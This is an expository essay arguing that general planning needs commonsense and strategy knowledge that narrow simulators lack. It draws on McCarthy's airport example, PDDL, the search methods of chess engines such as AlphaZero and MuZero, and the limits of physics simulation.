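# Common sense and general planning in AI: why narrow simulators are not enough

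## What does planning require, and what is the claim about common sense?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding, before acting, a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Computers have done this very well for decades in small, exactly specified worlds such as chess. But a chess program can't help with an errand. One explanation, which dates back to the 1950s, is that errands depend on a large stock of everyday knowledge, most of which people leave unstated because everyone already has it. On this view, a program that reproduces one domain perfectly still lacks the everyday knowledge a general planner needs.

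### The trip to the airport

The usual example is also the oldest. At a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, the computer scientist John McCarthy described a program that did not yet exist, the "advice taker", which would decide what to do by drawing logical conclusions from sentences in its memory. McCarthy imagined sitting at a desk at home and wanting to be at the airport, with the car at home too. The solution is to walk to the car and drive it to the airport. The interesting part is what a machine would have to know in order to work that out, and McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, wrote it down:

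- The person is at the desk. The desk and the car are both at home.
- The home and the airport are both in the county.
- Anything located at one place is also located at whatever larger place contains it.
- The home is small enough to walk across, and the county is small enough to drive across.
- A person can walk from one spot to another if a single walkable place contains both.
- A person who is at the car can drive it from where it stands to another spot if a single drivable place contains both.
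- After going somewhere, the person is there.
- The person wants to be at the airport.

In the paper, these facts are logical formulas. The first is `at(I, desk)`, and the same relation, "at", puts the home in the county. No premise makes the county walkable, so walking to the airport never comes up as an option.

Three more premises are not about cars or airports, and McCarthy described them as common to almost all problems of this sort. The first is that if an action is possible in one situation and brings about another, it leads from one to the other. The second is that two such steps can be chained. The third is that if a chain starts from the present situation and ends in something wanted, the planner should take that chain's first step.

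The desk and the car are both at home, and the home is walkable, so the person can get to the car by walking. Once there, the person can get to the airport by driving, because the car is at home, the home and the airport are both in the county, and the county is drivable. Chaining these two steps gives a program of action that gets the person to the airport, which was the goal. The last line of the proof is the command `do(go(desk, car, walking))`, which the machine then carries out.

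### Writing the problem down for a planner

Researchers today would write the same problem in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, call the de facto standard for representing planning problems. A PDDL problem has two parts. The domain model specifies which actions exist, when an agent can do each of them, and what each one changes. The other part describes a single task by listing the objects, the initial state and the goal. Here, a state is a set of facts describing the situation at one moment, and the goal is a condition that must be true at the end.

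Driving might look like this, in a simplified relative of the vehicle example that Fox and Long (2003), in *pddl2.1*, use to introduce the language:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?p - person ?c - car ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (in ?p ?c) (at ?c ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect       (and (at ?c ?to) (at ?p ?to)
                     (not (at ?c ?from)) (not (at ?p ?from))))
```

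Names with a question mark are blanks for the planner to fill in. A precondition must be true before an agent can do the action. In this case, the person must be in the car, the car must be at the starting point, and a road must join the two places. The effects are the facts that become true or false afterwards. Two conventions keep such descriptions short. The first, described in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), is that any fact the initial state omits counts as false. The second, from the original *PDDL* manual by Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), is that any fact an action's effects omit stays as it was. This spares the modeller the frame problem of having to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

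Given such a file, a planner searches by trying out possible sequences of actions in the model before anyone acts. In Fox and Long's example, driving also uses fuel, and each trip lowers the tank by one level, from full to half to empty. A car with a full tank is in Paris and a truck with half a tank is in Rome, and the goal is to have the truck in Paris and the car in Rome. One of the three possible first actions is to drive the truck to Berlin, where it arrives empty and cannot leave. No plan that starts with that action can reach the goal, so the planner has to try another. Driving the truck straight to Paris works, and the car can reach Rome in two trips, through Berlin.

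A classical planner is a program that does this for any domain, as long as someone gives it the model in a formal language. The term "classical" implies some large assumptions: only the planner's actions change anything, every action has a predictable outcome, and the whole state is observable.

The drive action above doesn't include fuel, so a planner would send a car with an empty tank to the airport, and the plan would be correct according to the model. Fox and Long thought to include fuel, but they did not include traffic or driving licences.

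### The procedure is general, the knowledge is not

None of the search machinery is specific to vehicles. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, describes planners as one kind of "solver", a program that accepts any problem of a certain mathematical form and computes a solution without training. The guidance that keeps the search manageable can also be general. A common trick is to pretend that actions never make anything false, so that after the drive the car is both at home and at the airport. This easier problem can be solved quickly, and the length of its solution is a rough estimate of how far away the real goal is. The estimate can be computed for blocks, trucks or airports without any knowledge specific to them. Classical planning remains hard in the worst case, with running times that can grow exponentially in the number of variables, but the difficulty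 is computational, and the same researchers can work on it for every domain at once. A solver cannot start from nothing, however, because "solvers need models", as Geffner puts it.

Describing the airport problem to a computer proved harder than solving it. Some forty years after the Teddington conference, Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues, in *Getting to the Airport*, wrote the problem out in a modern action language and gave it to a general program called the Causal Calculator, which translated it into propositional logic and passed it to an off-the-shelf solver. The run took 0.08 seconds and produced McCarthy's two steps. The researchers had to add, for instance, that a car is too big to fit in the immediate neighbourhood of a desk, which is why nobody can drive from the airport back to the desk in one step. They called the problem's difficulty "representational rather than algorithmic"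 and acknowledged that people, not the program, had picked out the relevant premises.

Supplying the domain model is still skilled work. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes formulating planning problems as often manual and labour-intensive. Balyo and colleagues, who work at a company that uses planners to test video games, have an expert write one domain model per game and reuse it for hundreds of tests. They asked six language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text) to translate testers' plain-English goals into PDDL. The models, all from 2025, translated between 92% and 96% of 90 goals correctly, but each prompt contained the finished domain model. Language models can draft domain models too, and the survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) presents this as a way to avoid depending on specialists. That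 may well move the work from a person to a program, but the program still has to get the knowledge from somewhere.

### Two kinds of knowledge

Commonsense knowledge is what nearly every adult knows about objects, people, time, causes and everyday activities. Davis (1990), in the encyclopedia entry *Commonsense Reasoning*, counts only what "every schoolchild" knows, plus the methods for drawing obvious conclusions from it. Davis lists planning among the tasks that require some common sense.

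McCarthy returned to the subject in a 1984 lecture, where the section *Common Sense Knowledge* covers the main areas. It starts with the effects of events, especially one's own actions, because a program that cannot determine these effects cannot plan intelligently. It then covers events that overlap in time, and objects that take up space and move. A planner may also need knowledge about knowledge, such as the fact that travel agents know how to book flights, and it may need to represent what other people believe, want and dislike. The last area is everyday physics, such as what happens to a glass of water when someone knocks it off a table. A trip to the airport can require all of these kinds of knowledge. For example, the check-in desk may close while the traveller is stuck in traffic, the suitcase has to fit in the boot, and the neighbour who promised a lift may have forgotten.

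Strategy knowledge is general knowledge of how to pursue any goal, such as keeping options open or doing the riskiest step first so that a failure wastes little effort. Davis's entry contains two good examples, though not under that name. Someone who wants to telephone Mary but does not know her number should plan to look it up and then dial. Someone who plans to post a letter need not decide in advance which envelope, stamp and mailbox to use, because the nearest ones will do. The strategy in each example applies beyond telephones and letters. McCarthy's three all-purpose premises are strategy knowledge in nearly its most elementary form.

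Ghallab and colleagues designed PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain and deliberately left out "advice", meaning hints about which actions suit which goals, although they expected most planners to need some. Such hints are usually tied to one domain, so they are narrower than strategy knowledge, but both concern how to choose among actions rather than what the actions do.

The boundary between knowledge and procedure is not firm. In the *What Is Common Sense?* section of the 1984 lecture, McCarthy observed that one programmer can write down as a fact what another builds in as a method of reasoning. For example, the advice taker uses a premise to chain two actions, while a classical planner does this in ordinary program code. A planner with no strategic facts in its files may therefore still have a good deal of strategy in its code, and any test of a claim about strategy knowledge has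 to account for this.

### The claim

With these terms the claim has three parts.

1. Planning across everyday domains requires broad knowledge of the world.
2. It also requires general knowledge of strategy.
3. A narrow simulator supplies neither. (A simulator is a program that takes a full description of a state and computes the states that follow. It is narrow if its makers fixed the states, actions and laws in advance for one domain, such as chess or fluid flow.)

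"Requires" can mean either that the knowledge has to get into the problem somehow or that the planning system itself has to hold it. The Causal Calculator's success supports only the first, weaker reading, because the researchers held the knowledge and typed the relevant part into a file. McCarthy wanted the second, stronger one. Apart from the goal and the person's current location, the advice taker was supposed to have every premise in memory already, in a form general enough that nobody could accuse its makers of having anticipated this particular trip.

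The weaker reading is hard to dispute, and it has little practical consequence where an expert is available for each new domain. A system that takes arbitrary errands from strangers has no such expert, so for that system the stronger reading becomes a serious proposition about how to build it. Even when a program has a perfect model of its own domain, someone must judge whether it is usable in a given situation. McCarthy points out in his draft abstract *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983) that until programs have some general common sense, a human must use their own to make that judgment.

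### Is it a truism?

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was in the audience at Teddington and thought McCarthy's paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". In *Discussion of the Paper*, he first criticized the logic. If "at" means "right next to", he argued, it can't be transitive, or everything would be next to everything. He also said that "walk to your car" could not follow from the premises by sound deduction, because it might be cheaper to call a taxi or wiser to cancel the flight. The argument also left out the time of the flight, the distance and the speed of the car. His main objection, though, was about the premises that McCarthy expected to find in memory. If the point was only that a machine must have a human's knowledge to behave like a human, it was "surely not a very important remark". He also asked how a machine that held countless millions of facts would pick out the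 dozen that bear on getting to the airport. He did not believe that any program could sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones for whatever problem came along.

McCarthy replied that the example was meant to help people think about the kinds of reasoning involved, not to be a practical problem. The remark about memory explained why the premises did not include "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". A machine would need a sentence like that for every pair of places in the county. People plainly do not store them all, so it would be cheating to let the machine start with one. McCarthy agreed that practical problems would need a far more complex model. The disagreement was over whether the toy version already contained the conceptual difficulties, so that solving them there would make the rest easy.

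Lifschitz and colleagues revisited the exchange and agreed with Bar-Hillel about "at", because sitting at a desk does not mean occupying part of it. They answered the taxi objection by arguing that a plan satisfies the statement of a problem rather than following from it, much as a number can satisfy an equation that has other solutions. But they conceded that researchers had about as little to say as in 1959 about how to pick out the relevant facts, so the objection Bar-Hillel cared about most remained unanswered.

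The charge of triviality came up again at McCarthy's lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), which was about programs that embody a specialist's knowledge. A listener remarked that saying programs need common sense was like saying that one could save the air fare by flying unaided. McCarthy answered, in the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, that the need for common sense "is not a truism", because many useful programs do without it. One was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections and performed on a par with specialists in tests of its intended use. It had entries for bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but none for doctors, hospitals or death. The physician was supposed to supply the common sense, for example by noticing that a cholera patient would die if treated as MYCIN advised.

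MYCIN is a weaker exception than it looks, since it did not plan. It went from findings to a recommended treatment without predicting what the treatment would do. McCarthy imagined an antibiotic that was useful only in patients without a fever. For a patient with a fever, MYCIN would have needed a plan to bring the fever down and check that it had gone before giving the drug. McCarthy's other exception, the chess program, is stronger because it looks ahead through the consequences of its own actions without any common sense.

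## How does a chess engine look ahead, and what has it been given?

A chess engine looks ahead without any common sense, as McCarthy acknowledged. But each step of its method relies on something people decided before the program ran.

*Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) defines a board game by rules that specify the starting state, the moves allowed in every state, the states that end play, and the result in each of those. A state is the position of every piece and whose turn it is. Both players can see all of it, and each move leads to exactly one new state, which they can work out in advance.

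### The tree of positions

The engine's simulator is a move generator, which is the rules of chess written as code. For any position, it lists the legal moves and computes the position each one leads to. Running it again on those positions produces the opponent's replies, and so on. The result is a tree with the current position at the root and one branch for every move.

The tree grows very fast: Epstein's *Game Playing* (1999) puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at 35, so looking ahead six half-moves, three by each side, means about 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, lines of play. The engine can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and estimates how good each position it reaches there is.

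For decades, programmers wrote the formula for this estimate by hand. In 2016, Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, measured features such as the value of the pieces, their mobility, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The formula in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about 8,000 such terms, and grandmasters helped tune them.

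Minimax is the rule for carrying these estimates back up the tree. It takes the highest score among the branches where the engine is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the engine. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) illustrates this with a tiny tree. The engine can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 6, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B leads to a position worth 2.

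The engine can stop here, because B is worth at most 2, whatever the other reply leads to, and A already guarantees 3. Skipping the last position is called alpha-beta pruning, after two numbers the engine keeps during the search. Alpha is the score the engine can already guarantee, and beta is the most the opponent will allow in the branch being examined. Once beta is no higher than alpha, the rest of the branch cannot affect the choice. McCarthy suggested the idea to a chess programmer at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and several other people came up with it independently.

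Pruning never changes the answer, but how much work it saves depends on the order in which the engine examines the moves. If it had started with B in Plaat's example, it would have had to look at all four positions. If the engine always examines the best move first, it needs to look at only 2*w*^(*d*/2) − 1 final positions in a tree with *w* moves per position and an even depth of *d* half-moves. For 35 moves and six half-moves, that is 85,749 positions, or about one in 21,000 of the full number. To show that a move is sound, the engine must check every reply to it, but a single strong reply is enough to refute a bad move, so the branches multiply only at every second half-move.

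Real engines get close to this ideal. They search one half-move deep, then two, then three, and each time they start with the moves that did best in the shallower search. According to Plaat, the first move a strong program examines is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

### AlphaZero: learning what to look at

Minimax and alpha-beta work for any game of this kind. Only the move generator, the evaluation formula and the rules of thumb about which branches to skip are specific to chess. In 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that works without the formula or the rules of thumb. It has a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, which indicates how promising the move looks, and a value for the position, which is the expected result of the game.

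AlphaZero searches promising lines of play thoroughly and barely explores the others. It runs a series of simulations, 800 per move during training. Each starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into the record of every move along the path.

At each position on the way down, the program has to choose which move to follow. It picks the one with the highest score under this rule, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give in full:

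```
score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

c = 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652)
```

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move *a* so far, where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The second term is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves with a high P(a) that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks each time the move is tried.

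Suppose 36 simulations have passed through a position with two moves. The first move has an average value of 0.60, a probability of 0.6 and 29 visits. The second has an average value of 0.40, a probability of 0.4 and 7 visits. The logarithm is negligible at these numbers, so c is 1.25.

- First move: 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 6/30 = 0.75
- Second move: 0.40 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 6/8 = 0.775

The search follows the second move, even though it looks clearly worse so far. If that simulation leaves the move's average at 0.40, its score falls to about 0.74 and the search goes back to the first move. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

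The network starts with random settings and learns from games that the program plays against itself. After each game, training moves the network's value for each position towards the game's result, and its move probabilities towards the share of visits each move received in the search. Search usually finds slightly better moves than the network does alone, so the network can keep improving by imitating it. For chess, training took nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

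Silver and colleagues say that AlphaZero had no knowledge of chess except the rules. The program used the rules to work out the position after each move, detect the end of a game and score it. The rules also determined how the researchers encoded positions and moves for the network. The researchers made three other adjustments for the game, none of which involved chess strategy. They matched the network's layout to the grid of the board, scaled the random noise in the search to the typical number of legal moves, and declared very long games drawn.

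### MuZero: learning the model as well

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to compute the next position, list the legal moves, and recognise when a game is over. MuZero, DeepMind's next program, replaced the rules with a learned model for all three. One part of its network turns the recent history of the game into a hidden state, an array of numbers. A second part takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts move probabilities and a value from the hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from the board position. Training requires only that the predicted moves, values and rewards be accurate over five steps into the future, so the hidden state doesn't have to correspond to a chessboard.

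MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and was slightly better at Go. It also set a record for average score across 57 Atari video games. Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped the method could be applied to real-world problems that have no perfect simulator.

In every practice game, MuZero still relied on a program that contained the rules of chess, listed the legal moves in the actual position and reported who had won. People also chose what the network received as input. For chess, they extended the history of positions from 8 to 100 because MuZero could not otherwise predict certain draws. Its model was deterministic, and the method did not directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

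A learned model also makes errors that a rulebook does not. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained dozens of MuZero agents on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The agents' models predicted rewards well over short stretches of familiar behaviour, but the errors grew as the predictions reached further ahead and as they involved actions the agent was less likely to take. The researchers then removed the learned move probabilities, so that the search was no longer steered toward likely actions. Planning then failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It partly worked for the pole, though far less well than the same search in the true simulator.

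These are small tasks, and the weakness does not appear everywhere. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's model worked as well as the real rules in searches a hundred times longer than those used in training. Still, the weakness matters for errands, because past behaviour does not cover unusual ones.

### What a game gives its player

Both programs start with a good deal that a traveller at a desk does not have.

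- **The board is the whole state.** AlphaZero's input for chess is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8. They record the pieces over the last eight half-moves, plus facts that a photograph of the board would not show, such as who may still castle. Someone who knew chess could make that list complete. Nobody has such a list for the trip to the airport. The fuel in the tank, the time of the flight, the passport, roadworks and whether a relative has borrowed the car could all matter, and several of them are not visible from the desk.
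- **The list of actions is closed.** The network's output for chess has 4,672 slots, one for every move that the encoding can express, and the program blanks out the illegal ones. A traveller can drive, but can also call a taxi, beg a lift from a neighbour or change the booking. If the encoding has no slot for taxis, no amount of searching will turn one up.
- **Effects are exact.** A rook that moves to a square is then on that square. The opponent's reply is uncertain, but the move generator lists every possibility. The drive, on the other hand, may take forty minutes or two hours, and the car may not start. Nobody can write out everything that might happen on the way.
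- **The rules supply the score.** A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. McCarthy's formal goal was only to be at the airport, and a traveller who gets there after the plane has left has achieved it. The real goal also involves money, safety and other people's plans, and someone has to decide how much each of these counts.
- **Practice is free and unlimited.** At one trip a day, 44 million trips to the airport would take about 120,000 years. A chess program can set up the pieces again after a loss, but a missed flight stays missed.

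### Strategy in terms of squares

Strong engines shelter the king, keep their pieces mobile and give up material for a lasting advantage. These skills certainly deserve to be called strategy, but in the program they are calculations about a board.

This is plain in Stockfish's hand-written features. AlphaZero has none, so in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside its network. They defined each concept as a function that computes a number from the network's input. King safety, for example, is a score based on the position of the pieces. Using positions from human games, they tested whether a linear formula could recover that number from the network's internal activity. For many concepts it could, often more accurately than from the raw input. Early in training, the balance of material was the best predictor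 of the network's value for a position, while king safety and mobility became important only much later.

The method finds correlations, so it cannot prove that the network uses these concepts to choose moves. Even if the network does use them, McGrath and colleagues found only a quantity that depends on which pieces stand on which squares, and that quantity is undefined for a desk, a car and a motorway. A human player might learn from chess to protect, in general, anything they must not lose, but the network could not apply that lesson to a passport, which its input cannot represent.

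Tempo, the advantage of being a move ahead, is a similar case. Stockfish's search included a shortcut called null-move pruning, which assumes that passing would be worse than making a move. This is nearly always true in chess, and the engine had a simple test for zugzwang, the rare positions in which every move does harm. The same assumption would be a bad guide for a trip to the airport, where it is often best to wait, for instance until the traffic clears or the neighbour comes home.

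AlphaZero's more original ideas are of the same kind. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from the program that do not appear in human games and tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them. Compared with human players, AlphaZero put less emphasis on material and switched more readily between the two sides of the board.

The encoding differs even between board games. Silver and colleagues trained a new network for each game. The chess network takes 8 by 8 grids as input and the Go network takes 19 by 19 grids, so neither can process the other's board.

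### Is the model the only thing missing?

There is a good case that none of this counts against the engine as a planner. On this view, the algorithm is already general, and all the engine lacks for planning a trip to the airport is a model of trips. Silver and colleagues used the same learning algorithm, network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, changing only the amount of random noise, and MuZero extended the approach to video games. The idea of a general game player is older than either program. In 1999 Epstein described Hoyle, which could take the rules of any two-player board game without hidden information and learn it by playing. It had reached expert level at 18 games, all much smaller than chess.

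Geffner's distinction between solvers and learners helps show what this argument gets right. Solvers work from a given model, while learners acquire a mapping from inputs to outputs through experience. In a game, the input is the state and the output is an action. A learner needs long training on related problems but then responds almost at once, whereas a solver has to deliberate every time. Geffner compares two programs that do about equally well at Atari games. DQN is a learner that plays by reflex after a great deal of practice, while IW(1) is a solver that plays a new game straight away but takes about half a second over each move.

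IW(1) also supports the case for generality because it doesn't need a list of each action's preconditions and effects, as long as it can run the game forward and check the result. A solver of this type could plan errands as soon as it had a program that simulates them, even if nobody could read the program's code.

AlphaZero combines the two approaches. Its network is a learner and its tree search is a solver, so it needs both experience and a model. In chess, one small file of rules provides both, because a program that has the rules can play against itself any number of times. MuZero instead learns a model from experience, but its experience came from programs that already simulated the games correctly. An errand planner starts with no simulator to practise in, and it cannot make enough real trips to learn one.

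The defenders of the engine are right about the search, but the missing model is most of the problem. A good simulator of errands would provide the state, the actions, their effects and simulated practice, so the traveller would only have to specify the score. In 2018, Geffner still counted several steps towards such a model as unsolved, including learning models from partial observations, discovering which variables matter, and coping with a world "not segmented into problems or tasks". The simulator would also have to include the everyday knowledge that the engine was supposed to do without, such as that cars run out of fuel and check-in desks close.

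## Where does a physics simulator stop helping a planner?

A physics simulator looks like a good starting point for simulating errands. Unlike the rules of chess, which apply only on a board, gravity, friction and collisions affect a suitcase the same way at home and at the airport. Free programs called physics engines compute how solid objects, cloth and liquids move, fast enough to animate a video game in real time. If such an engine covered everyday situations, a planner could try out actions in it as a chess program tries out moves.

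In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, Davis and Marcus (2016) concluded that simulation works best when the task is to predict what will happen, the program has complete information about the starting situation, a good theory of the objects exists, and the scales of time and space are not too far apart. Errands rarely meet all four conditions.

### The simulation loop

A physics simulator starts from a complete description of the state at one moment. It uses the laws of physics to compute an equally complete state one short time step later, then repeats the calculation from the new state until some stopping condition is met. It returns the whole sequence of states as its prediction.

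For a falling ball, the state can be just two numbers, the height and the upward velocity. With a time step of Δ seconds, the update is:

```
new height   = height + Δ × velocity
new velocity = velocity − Δ × g
```

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and the loop stops when the height is zero or less. If someone drops the ball from one metre and the time step is a tenth of a second, the simulator computes these states:

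| Time (s) | Height (m) | Velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | −0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.902 | −1.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.706 | −2.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.412 | −3.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | −4.90 |
| 0.6 | −0.470 | −5.88 |

The loop stops at 0.6 seconds, with the ball almost half a metre below the floor. A real ball would land after 0.45 seconds. The simulated ball is late because each update uses the velocity from the start of the step, even though the ball speeds up during the step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the simulated ball lands at 0.46 seconds, but the program needs 46 updates instead of six.

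### The disc that falls through another disc

A simulator can also miss an event if its time step is too long. Davis and Marcus imagine someone holding a compact disc flat in the air and dropping a second disc onto it from a metre above. The falling disc arrives at about 4.5 metres a second, so it covers 1.5 millimetres, roughly the thickness of a disc, in a third of a millisecond. With a longer time step, it can be above the other disc at one step and below it at the next. The program then never computes a state in which the discs touch, so it registers no collision and lets one pass through the other.

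Preventing this takes more than 1,300 updates for a fall that lasts less than half a second. An engine could instead calculate exactly when the next collision will happen and jump to that moment. But this calculation is extremely hard, and for rotating objects it was not known whether an algorithm could always do it.

Other errors build up gradually. If a programmer uses an update rule like the one above for a pendulum, the pendulum swings a little higher each time until it goes over the top. Many basic methods for simulating liquids slowly lose liquid. *Bouncing test*, an online comparison of physics engines for robotics, found a milder error of this kind in objects that should bounce forever without gaining or losing energy. Their total energy slowly rose, and faster simulations were less accurate.

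Specialists know these problems well and have better update rules for many of them. But a planner working alone has trouble detecting that anything is wrong. A person who sees one disc fall through another knows at once that the simulation has failed. A planner whose only information about physics comes from the simulator has nothing to check the result against, so it may accept a plan that depends on the error.

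### Three spheres, and a simulator with noise

A shorter time step does not fix every absurd result. In 2007, Boeing and Bräunl compared seven physics engines on simple problems with solid objects. According to Davis and Marcus, all seven predicted that three spheres, dropped one exactly on top of the next, would form a stack. This is a correct solution of the equations, because nothing pushes perfectly aligned spheres sideways. Real spheres are never perfectly aligned, and even the smallest deviation grows until the stack collapses.

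The natural fix is to run the simulation many times, shifting the spheres slightly at random each time. This is a simple case of Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws many versions of a situation from a probability distribution, simulates each one, and counts the outcomes. If a tower of blocks falls in 80 of 100 runs, the program estimates an 80% chance that the real tower will fall.

People may do something similar in their heads. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* that the mind contains an "intuitive physics engine" that runs a few rough, noisy simulations. In their first experiment, 13 people looked at pictures of 60 ten-block towers and rated from 1 to 7 whether each would fall. The researchers then simulated the towers in an ordinary physics engine, shifting the blocks at random, typically by about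 a fifth of the length of a block's shorter side, and adding a random force about as strong as a light tap. The model's answer for each tower was the average share of blocks that fell.

These answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same engine without noise reached only 0.64. One tower in the set was delicately balanced but would have stayed up. People rated it as one of the least stable, and it fell in almost all the noisy simulations.

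The same model also matched people's judgments on other questions. When people judged which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers. In the hardest experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table and said whether more red or more yellow blocks would end up on the floor. Even though the shapes of the blocks and the obstacles on the table varied, the model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.86 and 0.89 in the two versions of the task. From the spread in people's answers, Battaglia and colleagues estimated that each judgment rested on only three to seven simulations. Models that used only the visible geometry, such as the height of the tower, consistently did worse.

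This is the best evidence against drawing a sharp line between simulators and common sense. If the proposal is right, part of every adult's knowledge of objects is stored as a simulator that needs neither exact measurements nor much computation.

Researchers disagree about how large a part simulation plays in people's physical reasoning. In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) argue that it plays a small one. People who do well with block towers make basic mistakes about balance beams, which obey the same laws. People can place a bucket to catch a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string, but they draw the weight's path badly. In experiments by some of the same researchers, people found it hard to keep track of ten objects and often failed to notice when one or two appeared or vanished. They also rated two events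 happening together as more likely than one of those events alone, which would be impossible if they were counting outcomes across simulations.

Evidence also suggests that people skip the simulation when they can. In one study that Davis and colleagues describe, people watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted which of two targets it would reach first. When the layout meant that every possible path led to the same target first, people gave the right answer much earlier than a simulation model predicted, presumably because they saw that the exact path did not matter. According to *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, noisy simulations match people's predictions on many tasks, but reasoning from sufficiently general rules might match them too.

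### The nut, the bolt and the lost suitcase

The towers suited Monte Carlo simulation because the uncertainty was small and easy to describe. The viewer could see every block and was only slightly unsure where each one stood. In everyday life, people often know far less, and what they do know can be hard to turn into random samples.

Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation*, make the most general case for sampling. They define an idealised program called QUERY, which makes a random guess at how things might be, checks it against what is known, and tries again if it does not fit. In a simple example, QUERY draws a whole number from 1 to 180, and the known fact is that the number is divisible by 2, 3 and 5. Six numbers qualify, so on average one guess in thirty succeeds. They argue that much of everyday reasoning has this structure, with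 a richer model of the world in place of the numbers.

Davis and Marcus show how guessing and checking can break down. Suppose someone sees a nut on a bolt but cannot see the threads. Removing the nut will almost certainly take more than half a turn and fewer than 50. To work this out, a program would generate random nuts and bolts, discard the pairs that do not fit, and count the turns for the rest. With truly random shapes, it would never find a pair that fits. Even if the program already knew that both parts were round and threaded, and only the diameter, thread spacing and thread depth had to match, each to within one part in a hundred, about one pair in a million would fit.

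Freer and colleagues do not intend anyone to run QUERY literally, and researchers have developed more efficient methods that produce the same distribution. Davis and Marcus doubt that these methods would work for detailed geometry. A programmer could write a generator that produces each nut to fit its bolt, but would have to know how nuts and bolts work. A planner that writes its own generator needs the same knowledge before the simulation starts.

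Sampling can also miss rare events that matter. Someone standing under a scaffold sees a tool balanced near the edge and wants to know whether it is safe to stay. If the tool has a one in a thousand chance of hitting them, there is about a 90% chance that none of a hundred simulations will show a hit.

The lost suitcase is a harder case for simulation. A traveller packs a shirt, locks the suitcase and checks it in on a flight to Chicago. The airline loses it, and three days later it turns up in Dallas, battered but still locked. Nobody can simulate those three days, because nobody knows who handled the suitcase, what it fell off or how it got to Texas. There is no sensible way to assign probabilities to the possibilities, so a simulator has nothing to sample from. But we can conclude that the shirt is still inside from the single rule that an object in a closed container stays there as long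 as the container stays closed and intact.

Rules like this are especially useful for planning because planning often happens before the details are settled. In Davis and Marcus's example, someone going out to buy a dining table can tell that they won't be able to carry it home on foot, even though they haven't chosen one yet. A simulator would need the table's dimensions and weight. Similarly, a traveller who zips a passport into an inside pocket does not need to predict how it will move around during the trip.

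### Choosing what to simulate

Even with full information, someone has to decide which features of a situation the simulator should represent. This takes knowledge, even for a pendulum. A physics student would treat the weight as a single point that moves along a circle. This is easy to compute and often very accurate, but the student has to know in advance that the string will stay taut. An off-the-shelf engine might treat the weight as a solid shape and the string as a limit on the distance between its two ends. This version also covers a slack string, but it needs more information and computation.

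Neither version allows the string to tangle, knot, twist, unravel or get in the way of the weight, though anyone who has played with a toy on a string has seen most of these things happen. Few if any physics engines allowed them when Davis and Marcus wrote. The most detailed model is not always the best choice, because it is slower and requires measurements that the planner may not have. Davis and Marcus knew of no general algorithm for choosing a model.

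A bad choice of model can change the answer completely. Davis and colleagues reproduce a test in which three engines simulated a robot submarine following a wall and predicted radically different paths, although all three used accepted methods for simulating fluids. For some ordinary objects, there is no good model. Most people know that scissors will not cut firewood, but a programmer would struggle to find a usable theory of household cutting tools in the engineering literature. Doors are so hard to simulate well that most video game designers make them open without simulating the physics, Davis and colleagues add.

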